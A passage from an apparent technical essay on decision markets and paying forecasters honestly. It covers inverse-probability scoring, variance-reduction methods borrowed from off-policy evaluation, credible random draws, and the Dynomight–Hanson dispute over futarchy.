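ElKashef's experiment was simpler than Forsell's. Its 96 participants traded in groups of four on two urns, each of which was equally likely to be red or blue. A red urn held eight red balls and two blue ones, and a blue urn held the reverse. In each group, two people each saw one ball from the first urn, and the other two each saw one ball from the second. An observer who saw both balls from an urn should put the chance that the urn was red at 94% if both balls were red, and at 50% if one was red and the other blue. ElKashef could therefore measure how far each final price was from the forecast that the group's combined information supported.

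Different participants traded under three different rules:

- **Both urns:** the experimenter revealed the colour of both urns, and each correct security paid $1. This amounted to two ordinary prediction markets.
- **Deterministic:** the experimenter revealed only the urn that the market considered more likely to be red. Correct securities for that urn paid $1.
- **Random:** the experimenter revealed the urn that looked more likely to be red with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Correct securities paid $1.33 or $4, the inverse of those probabilities.

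The deterministic rule gives traders the same reason to misreport as the last forecaster in the solar and wind example, because buying blue securities for an urn makes the experimenter less likely to reveal that urn.

ElKashef found that the decision markets combined the traders' private information, and that how well they did so depended on whether the decision rule gave traders an incentive to be honest. Her result differs from Forsell's, possibly because her design was simpler. But compared with the deterministic rule, the random rule both added a random draw and divided the payouts by the probabilities. Separating these effects would require a fourth group that faced the random draw but received $1 for every correct security.

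The probabilities were also moderate. ElKashef's less favoured urn had a 25% chance of being chosen, and the smallest chance in the replication market was about 12%, so the largest payouts were 4 and 8.5 times the ordinary amount. A company might want to take its worse-looking option only 1% of the time. It would then have to offer 100 times the ordinary amount, and people may respond quite differently to a security that is worthless 99% of the time.

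## Inverse propensity weighting and what it teaches about variance

Statisticians were dividing observations by small probabilities long before anyone used the same method to pay forecasters, and they have several remedies for the high variance that results. Most of these remedies accept a little bias to reduce variance. That tradeoff is often worthwhile for a statistician, but it can be a bad one for somebody paying a forecaster, because a bias that depends on the forecast gives the forecaster a reason to lie.

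### From surveys to off-policy evaluation

In 1952 Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator for surveys that are more likely to include some people than others. Suppose a survey interviews each city resident with probability 1/1,000 and each villager with probability 1/100. Each city interview then stands for 1,000 people and each village interview for 100. To estimate the country's total income, the statistician divides each interviewed person's income by their probability of being interviewed and adds up the results. The estimate is right on average as long as everybody has some chance of an interview.

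In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) trace inverse propensity scoring back to this estimator. Machine-learning researchers apply inverse propensity scoring to off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy for choosing actions to estimate how well another would perform. The policy that gathered the data is called the logging policy, and an action's propensity is the probability that the logging policy took it.

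For example, a website shows each visitor ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1. Out of 1,000 visitors, 90 happen to see ad B, and 8 of them click on it. The owner wants to know what the click rate would be if everyone saw ad B. Inverse propensity scoring divides each of the 8 clicks by 0.1 and divides the total by 1,000 visitors, which gives an estimate of 8%.

The terms correspond closely to those for conditional forecasts:

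| Off-policy evaluation | Conditional forecasts |
|---|---|
| Logging policy | Decision rule |
| Propensity | Probability of the action, d(a) |
| Reward | Score |
| Overlap: the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy might take | Full support |
| Value of always taking one action | Expected score of that action's row |

The inverse-probability score is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate from a sample of one action. It estimates the sum, over the population of all actions, of the expected score of each action's row. Chen and colleagues similarly say that the decision maker has to implement an unbiased estimator of the future, which requires sampling from it at random.

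### Why bias matters more when it affects a payment

Statisticians usually judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which is its variance plus the square of its bias. When the company chooses solar with probability 0.1, the payment for the solar correction has a variance of 4.40. A statistician would accept a bias of 0.2 to halve that variance, because the bias adds only 0.04 to the mean squared error. But a bias of 0.2 is nearly as large as the total amount the forecaster expects to earn by being honest.

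Write B(P) for the bias of the payment when the forecaster reports the table P. Then

Expected payment = Σ E[s | a] + B(P)

where s is again the undivided score. If B is the same for every report, it does no harm. If B varies with the report, the forecaster will give up some accuracy to increase it. Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, a misreport of ε costs 2ε². If the misreport also raises B by βε, the best misreport is β/4, so a slope of 0.1 shifts the forecast by 2.5 percentage points. A decision rule that favours the best-looking action can do much more damage, because B may jump when two actions change places. A forecaster can then collect the whole jump with a small lie.

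Learning algorithms also exploit errors in off-policy estimates, but in a different way. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* gives an example in which inputs and outputs are both numbered from 1 to k. The loss is −2 if the output matches the input and −1 otherwise, so no policy can have an average loss below −2. The logging policy picks outputs at random. If every input in the log is different, a policy that repeats the logged choices has an estimated loss of −k or lower, because each of its losses is multiplied by k. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting.

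The estimate in the example is unbiased for any policy fixed in advance. The error arises because the algorithm picks a policy after seeing which actions the log contains. A forecaster has to report before the random draw, so they can exploit only an error that persists on average, not one due to chance in that draw. Simply dividing by the action's probability is therefore safer for paying forecasters than for training algorithms.

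### Clipping the weights

Clipping puts a cap M on the weights, so that the score is multiplied by 1/d(a) or by M, whichever is smaller. According to *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026), it is the most prominent way to reduce variance apart from self-normalization, which is discussed below. With clipping, each row contributes

min(1, M × d(a)) × E[s | a]

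to the expected payment. The contribution now depends on the probability of the action whenever the cap applies.

Suppose the company takes the better-looking action with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, and caps the weights at 10. The standing forecast and the last forecaster's beliefs are the same as before.

| Last forecaster's report | Probability of solar | Expected payment with full weights | With weights capped at 10 |
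|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: solar 1/3, wind 2/5 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.19 |
| Solar 41%, wind 2/5 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 33% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The cap cuts both the reward for honesty and the penalty for a false wind forecast by nine-tenths. It barely changes the reward for the lies, because they make solar likely to be chosen and so give it a weight close to one. Raising the cap to 97, just below the full weight of 100, doesn't solve the problem. The forecaster still expects more from reporting 36.7% for solar and 36.6% for wind (0.218) than from honesty (0.216).

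Clipping the weights does less harm than capping the payments because it shrinks the scores for all of an action's outcomes by the same factor, so the honest forecast for that action still has the highest expected score. Clipping distorts incentives only for forecasters who can change the probability that an action is chosen.

Off-policy evaluation doesn't have this problem, because the choice of estimator doesn't change the logged data. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses the cap that minimizes the estimated mean squared error, and bounds the resulting bias by a term proportional to how often the weights exceed the cap. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), the bound on the bias depends on how much the two policies differ. For a statistician, both quantities are fixed by the data, but a forecaster can change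 the corresponding quantities by changing the report.

The exact cap may also matter little for estimation. In simulations for *Beyond IPS* (2026), which evaluates advertising systems, caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within 0.52 percentage points of one another at every level of overlap. The forecaster's incentives in the table are far more sensitive to the cap. A cap of 10 makes the reward for lying about ten times the reward for honesty, while a cap of 100 has no effect.

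If the decision maker sets a minimum probability for each action, the weights already have a limit, and a cap above that limit does nothing. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that when weights were already bounded, a cap of 5 raised the average error slightly, by 0.0005, and caps of 10 and 50 made practically no difference. It advises against treating control of the weights as a substitute for overlap. For a decision maker, this means raising the minimum probability if the payments are too large.

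### Self-normalization

In the website example, 90 visitors saw ad B, although the expected number was 100. Inverse propensity scoring makes no adjustment for this shortfall, but self-normalization corrects for it by dividing the weighted clicks by the sum of the weights (90/0.1 = 900) instead of by the 1,000 visitors. The estimate becomes 80/900, or 8.9%, which is the click rate among people who saw ad B.

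Swaminathan and Joachims use this estimator to prevent propensity overfitting. It is an average of observed losses, so it can't go below the lowest loss in the log. It is biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

With a single draw, self-normalization cancels the inverse-probability weight. The weighted score is s/d(a) and the weights sum to 1/d(a), so dividing the first by the second leaves s, the unweighted score, which rewards steering.

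With many draws, the result is closer to the inverse-probability score. Suppose the company has n sites, uses one forecast for all of them and draws solar or wind separately for each, with probability 0.9 for the action that looks better. It pays the forecaster twice the self-normalized average score because there are two actions. As n grows, the payment approaches the sum of the two rows' expected scores. The table compares an honest report with one of 36.7% for solar and 36.6% for wind, which puts solar narrowly ahead.

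| Number of sites | Expected payment for honesty | Expected payment for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.395 |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.269 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 0.222 | 0.218 |

The forecaster benefits from the lie until the company has about 220 sites. In a finite sample, the action with the lower probability gets less than half the total weight on average. The forecaster has improved only the solar forecast, so they want solar to get more than half. At any number of sites, a forecaster whose beliefs about solar and wind are close enough still gains by reversing the order of the two, because the reversal has almost no downside.

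*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a similar failure in machine learning. If an algorithm can choose policies at or beyond the edge of the logged actions, it can raise its estimated reward just by shrinking the sum of the weights.

Self-normalization is unreliable even as a way to reduce variance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that it helped in some settings with very large weights, made no significant difference in others and sometimes slightly increased the error.

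### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline reduces variance without changing the expected payment. The decision maker sets an amount b(k) for each action k before the draw and pays

Σ b(k) + (s − b(a)) / d(a)

where the sum runs over all actions and a is the action drawn. On average, the subtracted part comes to Σ d(a) × b(a)/d(a) = Σ b(a), which cancels the amount added. The expected payment is therefore Σ E[s | a] for every report, even if the baselines depend on the forecast or on the action probabilities. In the terms used above, B(P) is always zero.

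The variance is

Σ Var[s | a] / d(a) + Σ (E[s | a] − b(a))² / d(a) − (Σ (E[s | a] − b(a)))²

where Var[s | a] is the variance of the score over the outcomes of action a. The last two terms together are never negative, and they disappear if each b(a) equals E[s | a]. The decision maker doesn't know what the forecaster believes, but can calculate the score that the forecast itself predicts for each row. If the forecaster is honest, this is E[s | a], and the variance falls to its minimum:

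Variance = Σ Var[s | a] / d(a)

In the solar example, this minimum is only a small improvement. The score is +2/3 or −2/3 after solar, with an expected value of 2/9, so its variance is 4/9 − 4/81, or about 0.395. Dividing by 0.1 gives 3.95, compared with 4.40 without a baseline. Nearly all the variance comes from not knowing whether solar will make a profit, and a baseline set before the draw can't remove that. A baseline helps even less when the correction is smaller. If the standing forecast had been only ten percentage points too high, the best baseline would have reduced the variance by about 1%.

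A lone forecaster benefits more, because much of the plain quadratic score is predictable. With beliefs of 1/3 and 2/5 and the same probabilities, the variance falls from 3.26 to 1.03. The 2014 formula of Chen and colleagues has the same expected payment but a variance of 9.95. Baselines and the choice of slopes in that formula both use the same freedom to move money between actions.

Lowering the variance can increase a forecaster's largest possible loss. With the best baseline, the last forecaster in the solar example receives 0.22 if the company takes wind, 4.67 if it takes solar and makes a loss, and −8.67 if it takes solar and makes a profit. Without the baseline, the forecaster's largest possible loss was 6.67.

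With the baseline, exaggerating is also like selling insurance. Suppose the forecaster falsely reports that solar is certain to make a loss. That report implies a net score of 8/9, which the forecaster receives nearly 97% of the time. The rest of the time, solar makes a profit and the forecaster owes 25.8. These payments cancel on average, so a forecaster who can pay has no reason to exaggerate. One who can't pay can gain by exaggerating, so the company should ask for a deposit before using this kind of baseline.

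### Doubly robust estimation

Off-policy researchers call the baseline an additive control variate. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues that baselines are also better than self-normalization for estimation. Dudík and colleagues take their baseline from a model that predicts each action's reward. They start with the model's prediction and add the weighted prediction error whenever the logged action matches the new policy's choice.

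Dudík and colleagues call the method doubly robust because it works if either the reward model or the propensities are right. For a fixed logging policy, they show that its bias is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the error in the predicted reward and δ = 1 − p/p̂ measures the error in the estimated propensity p̂ when the true one is p. If either error is always zero, the bias is zero.

The experiments used nine standard classification datasets, turned into decision problems by revealing the loss for only one randomly chosen label per example. Inverse propensity scoring and doubly robust estimation were both unbiased, but the doubly robust estimates had smaller errors. A reward model on its own was much more biased. The later journal version, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), extends the method to policies that change over time, which introduces another small bias.

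This robustness doesn't automatically extend to payments. Consider a lone forecaster under the quadratic score, with the forecast's own predicted score as the baseline. Suppose the company thinks it takes solar with probability 0.2, but the true probability is 0.1. The solar row then contributes

b + (0.1/0.2) × (E[s | solar] − b) = ½b + ½E[s | solar]

If the forecast is honest, b equals E[s | solar] and the error in the probability has no effect, which is the double robustness property. But the incentive to be honest also depends on the expected score from a false report. With p for the reported solar forecast and q for the belief, b is Σ p(v)² and E[s | solar] is 2 Σ q(v)p(v) − Σ p(v)², so the contribution is Σ q(v)p(v). This is the expected value of a score equal to the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, and such a score rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks a loss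 has a 2/3 chance does best by reporting that it is certain.

A baseline that doesn't depend on the report avoids this problem. If b were fixed at 0.5, the same mistake would halve the incentive for the solar forecast, but an honest report would still be best as long as the forecaster couldn't affect the mistake or the decision. A company that isn't sure of its probabilities should therefore set its baselines without looking at the forecast it is scoring.

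### When the probabilities are unknown

Boeken and colleagues leave open whether someone who doesn't know the action probabilities, such as the buyer of a traffic forecast, can estimate the average inverse-probability score without bias. A short argument shows that this is impossible with a fixed number of observations.

Suppose the payer observes n independent choices between solar and wind after the same forecast, but doesn't know the probability d of choosing solar. Then no payment calculated from the record of actions and outcomes can be unbiased. The probability of any particular record is a polynomial in d, so the average payment is too. To be unbiased, the average payment would have to equal the sum of the two rows' expected scores, which doesn't depend on d. A polynomial that is constant over a range of values is constant everywhere, so the average payment would also equal that sum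 at d = 0. But at d = 0 the record contains no solar outcomes, so the average payment can't depend on solar's chance of a profit, while the sum does. Setting a minimum for d doesn't help, because the argument needs only a range of possible values.

The weight 1/d raises the same difficulty. Any estimate based on n draws has an average that is a polynomial in d, and 1/d is not a polynomial, so no such estimate of the weight is unbiased for every d.

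The obvious estimate divides each score by the observed frequency of the action. This amounts to averaging the scores for each action that occurred and adding up the averages. An action that never occurred contributes nothing, so the expected contribution of each row is

(1 − (1 − d(a))ⁿ) × E[s | a]

With ten observations, the factor in front is 0.65 for an action with probability 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for an action with probability 0.9. The last forecaster in the solar example would expect about 0.14 from reporting honestly and 0.21 from reporting 41% for solar.

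The payer can remove this bias by not fixing the number of observations in advance. One scheme, derived here from the formula and not taken from a published mechanism, is to wait until every action has occurred and then add up the scores of the first outcome after each action, without dividing them by the action's probability. The expected total equals the sum of the rows' expected scores, whatever the probabilities are. For the solar correction, the variance is 0.395, but the payer must wait for about ten decisions. The average of ten inverse-probability payments would have a variance of 0.44, so most of the reduction in variance comes from waiting for more decisions. The same forecast must also stay in use throughout the wait, and a deadline would bring back the bias.

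### Drawing again until the action recurs

A decision maker may be able to draw from a distribution without being able to calculate its probabilities, for example when a complicated program makes the choice. Neu and Bartók (2015), in *Importance Weighting Without Importance Weights*, studied a learning algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total past loss and takes the action with the lowest result. The algorithm is easy to run, but its action probabilities usually have no convenient formula.

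Their solution, called geometric resampling, works as follows:

1. Draw an action, carry it out and observe the outcome.
2. Draw again from the same distribution, without carrying out the new actions, until the first action comes up again.
3. Use the number of new draws, K, as the weight.

If an action has probability d, it takes 1/d new draws on average to see it again. Paying K × s, where K is the number of new draws, therefore has the same expected value as paying s/d, and the forecaster has the same reason to be honest. Across decisions, the average number of new draws equals the number of actions, because the company rarely has to wait for the actions that take long to recur.

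The random weight adds variance. Neu and Bartók show that the average of K² is (2 − d)/d², almost twice the square of the exact weight when d is small. For the solar correction at d = 0.1, the variance of the payment rises from 4.40 to 8.40. If new draws are easy to make, the company can repeat the second step and average the results. Averaging over ten values of K reduces the variance to 4.80.

Neu and Bartók stop after M new draws to limit the running time. This multiplies the expected payment for each action by 1 − (1 − d)ᴹ, the same factor that appears when a payer observes only M decisions. They prove that this bias does little harm to their learning algorithm if M is large enough. A company paying forecasters should not cap the number of draws, because the factor again makes steering profitable. Geometric resampling also can't help the payer in the traffic example, who can't redraw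 the drivers' choices without sending them out on the road.

### Scoring the gap from the best possible forecast

Boeken and colleagues propose another method that doesn't use the action probabilities at all. Steering pays under an undivided score because even a perfect forecast scores worse on unpredictable outcomes. Their method scores only the gap between the forecast and a perfect forecast for the action taken, a quantity called the divergence. For the Brier score, the expected penalty is

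Σ d(a) × (p(a) − f(a))²

where p(a) is the true chance of the event after action a and f(a) is the forecast. An honest forecaster who is right about the chances has an expected penalty of zero for any action probabilities, so steering can't improve on honesty.

The payer doesn't know p(a) and has to estimate it from repeated outcomes. If the forecast is 1/3 and the company builds solar plants at ten sites, four of which make a profit, the squared gap between the observed rate and the forecast is (0.4 − 1/3)² = 0.0044. But even a perfect forecast would usually differ from the observed rate by chance, so Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of this sampling error, p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of times the action occurred. Here the estimate is 0.4 × 0.6/9 = 0.0267, and subtracting it turns the penalty into a small bonus of 0.022. The payer then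 averages the results over the actions, weighting each by how often it occurred. Boeken and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased and give a similar one for numerical outcomes.

The formula needs at least two outcomes for every action. If solar has a probability of 0.1, the company needs 46 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing solar at least twice. But it can leave out actions it has seen fewer than two times. Whatever the counts are, an honest forecast still has an expected penalty of zero on the remaining actions, and a false one can't have less.

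Another advantage of divergence scoring is that it works even if the forecast affects outcomes other than through the action, provided that some forecast would be correct once announced. It also gives forecasters a strict incentive to be right about the action taken when the decision rule excludes other actions.

The incentive to forecast accurately is weak for rare actions, because the expected penalty for an error is multiplied by d(a), the probability of the action. If the company chooses solar with probability 0.01, an error of ten percentage points in the solar forecast has an expected penalty of only 0.0001. Dividing the Brier score by the probability raises that penalty to 0.01.

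Divergence scoring also fails if a market pays each trader for the improvement over the previous forecast. Both forecasts are measured against the same perfect forecast, so subtracting one divergence from the other cancels the perfect forecast's score. This leaves the undivided net score, and the incentive to steer remains. To avoid this, the payer would have to score each trader separately, which would cost more.

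Boeken and colleagues compared the estimates in a simulation of their earlier example, in which the decision maker tosses a coin a third of the time. They scored the correct forecast of 50% and 25% and a false one of 70% and 45%, using between 2 and 46 observations. Their description gives both 10,000 simulated datasets for each case and 400 repetitions, so it isn't clear how many they used. The corrected estimate of the divergence was right on average, while the uncorrected one was biased in small samples, though the bias shrank as the samples grew.

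The simulation tests the estimates but not the incentive to steer. Both forecasts lead the decision maker to take the first action with probability 5/6, so the false one gains nothing by changing the decision. The simulation omits the report of 40% for both actions, which gains by steering under the undivided score.

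## Making the random draw credible, and what can be had without it

The inverse-probability score gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if the decision maker takes the action drawn. If a company learns from its forecasters that solar is a worse investment than wind, and then draws solar, it would do better to ignore the draw and build wind. Forecasters who expect this will treat solar as having no chance of being built.

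### Drawing again

Chen and colleagues raised this problem in the 2011 paper that introduced the mechanism. Their example is a manager who runs a decision market to choose between two developers and must be willing to hire the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and think decision markets probably need a more credible design before anyone can use them in practice. Hudson (2024) adds in *Joint Scoring Rules* that human decision makers may not know the exact probabilities they give to each action.

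The payments make the temptation stronger. Suppose again that the wrong energy source costs the company $1 million, that it pays a single forecaster $1,000 per point, and that the draw picks solar with probability 0.01. If the company draws solar and builds it, it loses $1 million and owes the forecaster about $55,600 on average. If it instead builds wind and pretends to have drawn it, it owes about $500. Cheating saves it about $1,055,000.

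To see what cheating does to the forecasts, let d* be the stated probability of an action and d the true one. The company divides the score by d*, but the action happens with probability d, so its row contributes

(d / d*) × E[s | a]

to the expected payment. If this ratio stays the same whatever the forecast, it only strengthens or weakens the incentive to be accurate about that action. But a company that avoids the worse-looking action makes the ratio small for that action and large for the other, so a forecaster gains by changing which one looks worse.

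In the table, the company says it takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9. The last forecaster has the same beliefs as before. The company honours the draw, redraws once if it dislikes the result, or keeps drawing until it gets the action it wants.

| Last forecaster's report | Draw honoured | One redraw | Redraws until satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: solar 1/3, wind 2/5 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 |
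| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | −0.10 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Solar 41%, wind 2/5 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A single redraw cuts the true chance of the worse-looking action from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes both lies pay about ten times as much as honesty. Even if the forecaster thinks the company is only slightly more than about 1.8% likely to overrule an unwelcome draw, reporting just under 37% for both sources, with solar slightly ahead, has a higher expected payment than honesty.

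Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that forecasters have an incentive to report honestly as long as they believe the decision maker will score them in a strictly proper way. This helps a company with a good reputation, but an honest company that forecasters distrust gets the same false reports as one that cheats.

A company that expects to overrule half of its unwelcome draws could announce a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1 and divide by that. The payments would be larger, but the incentives would be right. A company that would never build the worse-looking plant can't make this correction.

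### Making the draw verifiable and binding

A trustworthy draw has to use the stated probabilities, and the company has to carry out the result. Public randomness can ensure that the draw uses those probabilities. After the market closes, the company publishes a list that assigns the numbers 00 to 09 to solar and 10 to 99 to wind. It then uses a number it can't influence, such as two digits from the next national lottery, so anyone can check the result. Trading must end before the number appears, because traders who knew it would know which forecasts would count.

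Without a public draw, forecasters have to rely on the company's record, which is weak evidence of how often it takes rare actions. Suppose a company claims to take the worse-looking action 10% of the time but never does. It would have to make 29 decisions before an honest company had less than a 5% chance of producing the same record. If the claimed rate were 1%, it would have to make 299. Telling a true rate of 9.8% from a stated 10%, a difference that matters to the last forecaster in the example, would take about 90,000 decisions.

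Public randomness doesn't force the company to build the solar plant if that action is drawn. The company could leave a deposit with a third party, who would keep it if the company didn't take the drawn action. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $1,055,000, the amount the company could save by cheating. Deposits therefore work best when taking the wrong action costs little, as in the replication market, where it wasted only some research money.

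The company could also hand the decision to a program that carries out the result automatically. Some designs for organizations that issue digital tokens already do this without a random draw, by comparing the token's price if a proposal passes with its price if it fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that a proposer can push the first price above the second without creating comparable value for the token's holders. It concludes that a robust system of this kind can't currently be both open to everyone and fully automatic, because human reviewers have to filter the proposals.

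If reviewers could veto an action after the draw, the original problem would return. They can safely review the options before trading opens, which is also when a company should remove any that might be catastrophic.

Audits offer another protection. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses them for advisers whose reports may influence the judgment that sets their pay, for example because the same language model reads the advice and grades it. Let ε be the most by which a report can shift the probabilities of the possible judgments, and L the most by which the judgment can change the payment. This influence reduces the adviser's incentive to be honest by at most 2Lε. If the payment can vary by $1,000 and ε is 0.05, the adviser still gains by being honest as long as honesty would earn over $100 more than dishonesty without the influence.

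Settling a random share of payments by a judgment the adviser can't influence reduces ε in proportion, so auditing half the payments would halve that figure to $50. Raising all the payments doesn't help, because it also raises L. Della Penna also argues that checking a system's outputs can't certify that ε is small when many judgments are possible, so the protection has to be part of the procedure. The arithmetic about track records leads to the same conclusion for random draws. It is easier to trust a draw the company could not have altered than to detect an alteration afterwards.

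### Acting on private information

Even an honest draw can produce misleading forecasts if the company acts on something the forecasters don't know. Suppose it has a confidential engineering report on its solar site, and the report is equally likely to be good or bad. Wind has a 40% chance of a profit either way.

| Engineering report | Solar's chance of a profit | Probability that the company takes solar |
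|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 0.9 |
| Bad | 10% | 0.1 |

If the company built solar regardless of the report, solar would make a profit 30% of the time. But the report is good in nine out of ten cases where the company builds solar, so solar makes a profit in 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46% of those cases.

The overall probability of solar is 0.5. If the company divides by that number, the solar row contributes

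(0.5 × 0.9 × E[s | good] + 0.5 × 0.1 × E[s | bad]) / 0.5 = 0.9 E[s | good] + 0.1 E[s | bad]

where E[s | good] and E[s | bad] are the expected scores for solar after each report. The forecaster does best by reporting 46%, which makes solar look better than wind. If the company divides by 0.9 after a good report and 0.1 after a bad one, the contribution becomes 0.5 E[s | good] + 0.5 E[s | bad], and the best forecast is 30%. The right divisor is the probability of the action given everything that influenced the choice and also bears on the outcome. Statisticians face the same problem when doctors give a treatment mainly to patients who are likely to recover.

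Dividing by the overall probability also lets forecasters influence the correct answer. If a pessimistic solar forecast makes the company choose solar only 1% of the time after a bad report, the share of solar plants that make a profit rises from 46% to almost 50%. The outcome given the action then depends on the forecast, so forecast-invariance fails.

The company can ask for a separate solar forecast for each possible engineering report. Boeken and colleagues recommend this general approach of conditioning the forecast on observed variables that separate the forecast from the outcome. Separate forecasts would also be more useful to the company, which wants to know whether solar's chance is 50% or 10%, not just the average. But the company must eventually reveal the report's contents, or forecasters can't check which probability it should have used. If it wants to keep the report secret,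 it can pay forecasters only when a separate coin toss chose the action, as in the exploratory scheme described earlier, because the report can't influence the coin.

### The dispute over futarchy

Hanson calls government by conditional markets futarchy, and a recent dispute about it concerns this problem of hidden information. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) argued that such markets estimate only conditional probabilities, and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) made a sharper version of the argument. The later essay compares the markets to the finding that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. Much of the difference arises because people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk a little.

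Dynomight's example of Tesla's board illustrates Hanson's 1999 warning about boards with private information. If the chair fired Elon Musk, traders might infer that she had turned against him and would go on to damage the company, so they would expect a low share price even if the dismissal itself helped.

Letting the market make the decision removes the chair's hidden motives, but Dynomight argues that it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pay $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A trader who expects the truth about coin B to come out before trading ends should pay more for B than for A, because B's price will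 rise and the bet will win if B always lands heads, while its price will fall and the bet will be refunded if it always lands tails.

Bolton Bailey turned this example into a real market in which he revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before trading ended. Traders bid B far above A until the reveal, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were right. Dynomight answered with a version in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer decides immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organizer reveals coin B's nature before deciding.

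In that version a contract on coin B is worth about 74 cents before the truth comes out. With probability one half the decision comes first and the contract wins 59% of the time. Otherwise it either wins for certain or brings a refund. The mistake does little harm here, since the coins are almost equally good. But by the same calculation the market would price coin B above coin A even if B had only a 43% chance of landing heads.

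In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone makes the decision. He says that he has discussed this problem since 1999 and that organizations can avoid it in practice by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the time of a decision just before making it. If they don't know when they will decide, they can open a market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as an additional option. The price of coin B would then be conditional on flipping it now, which leaves no time for news to arrive.

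Dynomight and Hanson therefore agree about the examples and disagree about how often real decisions resemble them. Hanson's remedies seem reasonable for a board that can fix the moment of its decision and let everyone with relevant knowledge trade, but many organizations can do neither. The remedies also do not change the forecaster's incentive to steer the decision. In the solar and wind example, no information arrives between the last report and the decision, yet the last forecaster still gains by lying.

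Hanson and Dynomight both accept randomizing as a solution. Hanson writes that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the bias. Dynomight says that fixes exist, including market versions of the methods statisticians use to estimate effects, but that "None are free". Hanson has also suggested a less demanding version, in which a government would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have adopted. It is easier to believe that a government will sometimes drop a good idea than that it will adopt a bad one. But because only rejections are random, a change that the market dislikes still has no chance of adoption, so traders have no strict incentive to forecast its effects correctly.

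The coin example also shows why randomizing needs the right divisor. Suppose the truth about coin B is certain to come out before trading ends. The table shows the highest price a trader could pay and still break even.

| Payment rule | Coin A | Coin B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the higher-priced coin, refund bets on the other | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| Flip the higher-priced coin with probability 0.9, refund bets on the other | $0.60 | $0.93 |
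| Same draw, no refunds, pay winners $1 divided by the coin's probability at the draw | $0.60 | $0.59 |

Randomness alone barely reduces the bias. Dividing by the probability of flipping coin B given the final prices removes it, because the news about coin B affects the choice only through those prices. Dividing by the overall probability of flipping coin B (0.572) would give 93 cents again.

Dynomight also proves that no payment formula can make people always bid their true beliefs if the organizer cancels bets whenever the final price is below some cutoff. In the proof, two traders disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases. Chen and colleagues used a similar argument for actions with probability zero. The proof doesn't apply to the last row of the table, because either coin could be flipped there whatever the final price.

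### Paying for a recommendation

A decision maker who can't commit to a random draw can still get useful advice by asking only which action to take. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a share of the profit, so that the expert also wants the most profitable action. The decision maker can then always follow the recommendation, but doesn't get forecasts for the other actions.

A related payment also elicits a forecast for the recommended action. Suppose the company only wants the highest chance of a profit, and the expert recommends an action and reports a chance p that it will make one. The company pays the expert 2p − p² if the action makes a profit and charges p² if it makes a loss. An expert who believes the chance is q expects 2pq − p², which is highest at p = q, where it equals q². The expected payment is 0.16 for recommending wind and reporting 40%, and 0.11 for recommending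 solar and reporting 1/3. The ordinary quadratic score made solar more attractive because it rewarded a predictable loss as much as a predictable profit, but q² rises only with the chance of a profit.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment of this kind exists exactly when some convex function with a subgradient everywhere ranks possible outcome distributions as the decision maker does. This condition always holds for a decision maker who maximizes expected value. It fails for a teacher who wants an exam question that half the class will get right, because the teacher's ideal lies between two extremes, where a convex function can't peak.

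With more than two outcomes, a decision maker who cares about expected value can learn less. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that a payment rule under which recommending the best action is always optimal can give a strict incentive to report that action's expected value, but nothing else about its outcomes. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would again favour predictable actions over good ones.

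They describe the payments that work as sales of shares in the project at rising prices. In the example with 2p − p², each share pays $1 if the project makes a profit, and the price after buying n shares is n/2 dollars. An expert who thinks wind has a 40% chance of making a profit buys 0.8 of a share, stopping when the price reaches 40 cents. The number of shares the expert buys reveals the forecast, and owning them gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action. The prices must not depend on which action the expert recommends.

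The model also covers a company with private information. The expert recommends an action for each thing the company might have learned, and holds shares that pay only if the company learned that thing. With several experts, the mechanism should not let anyone sell shares they don't own, because an expert who did so would profit if the project failed.

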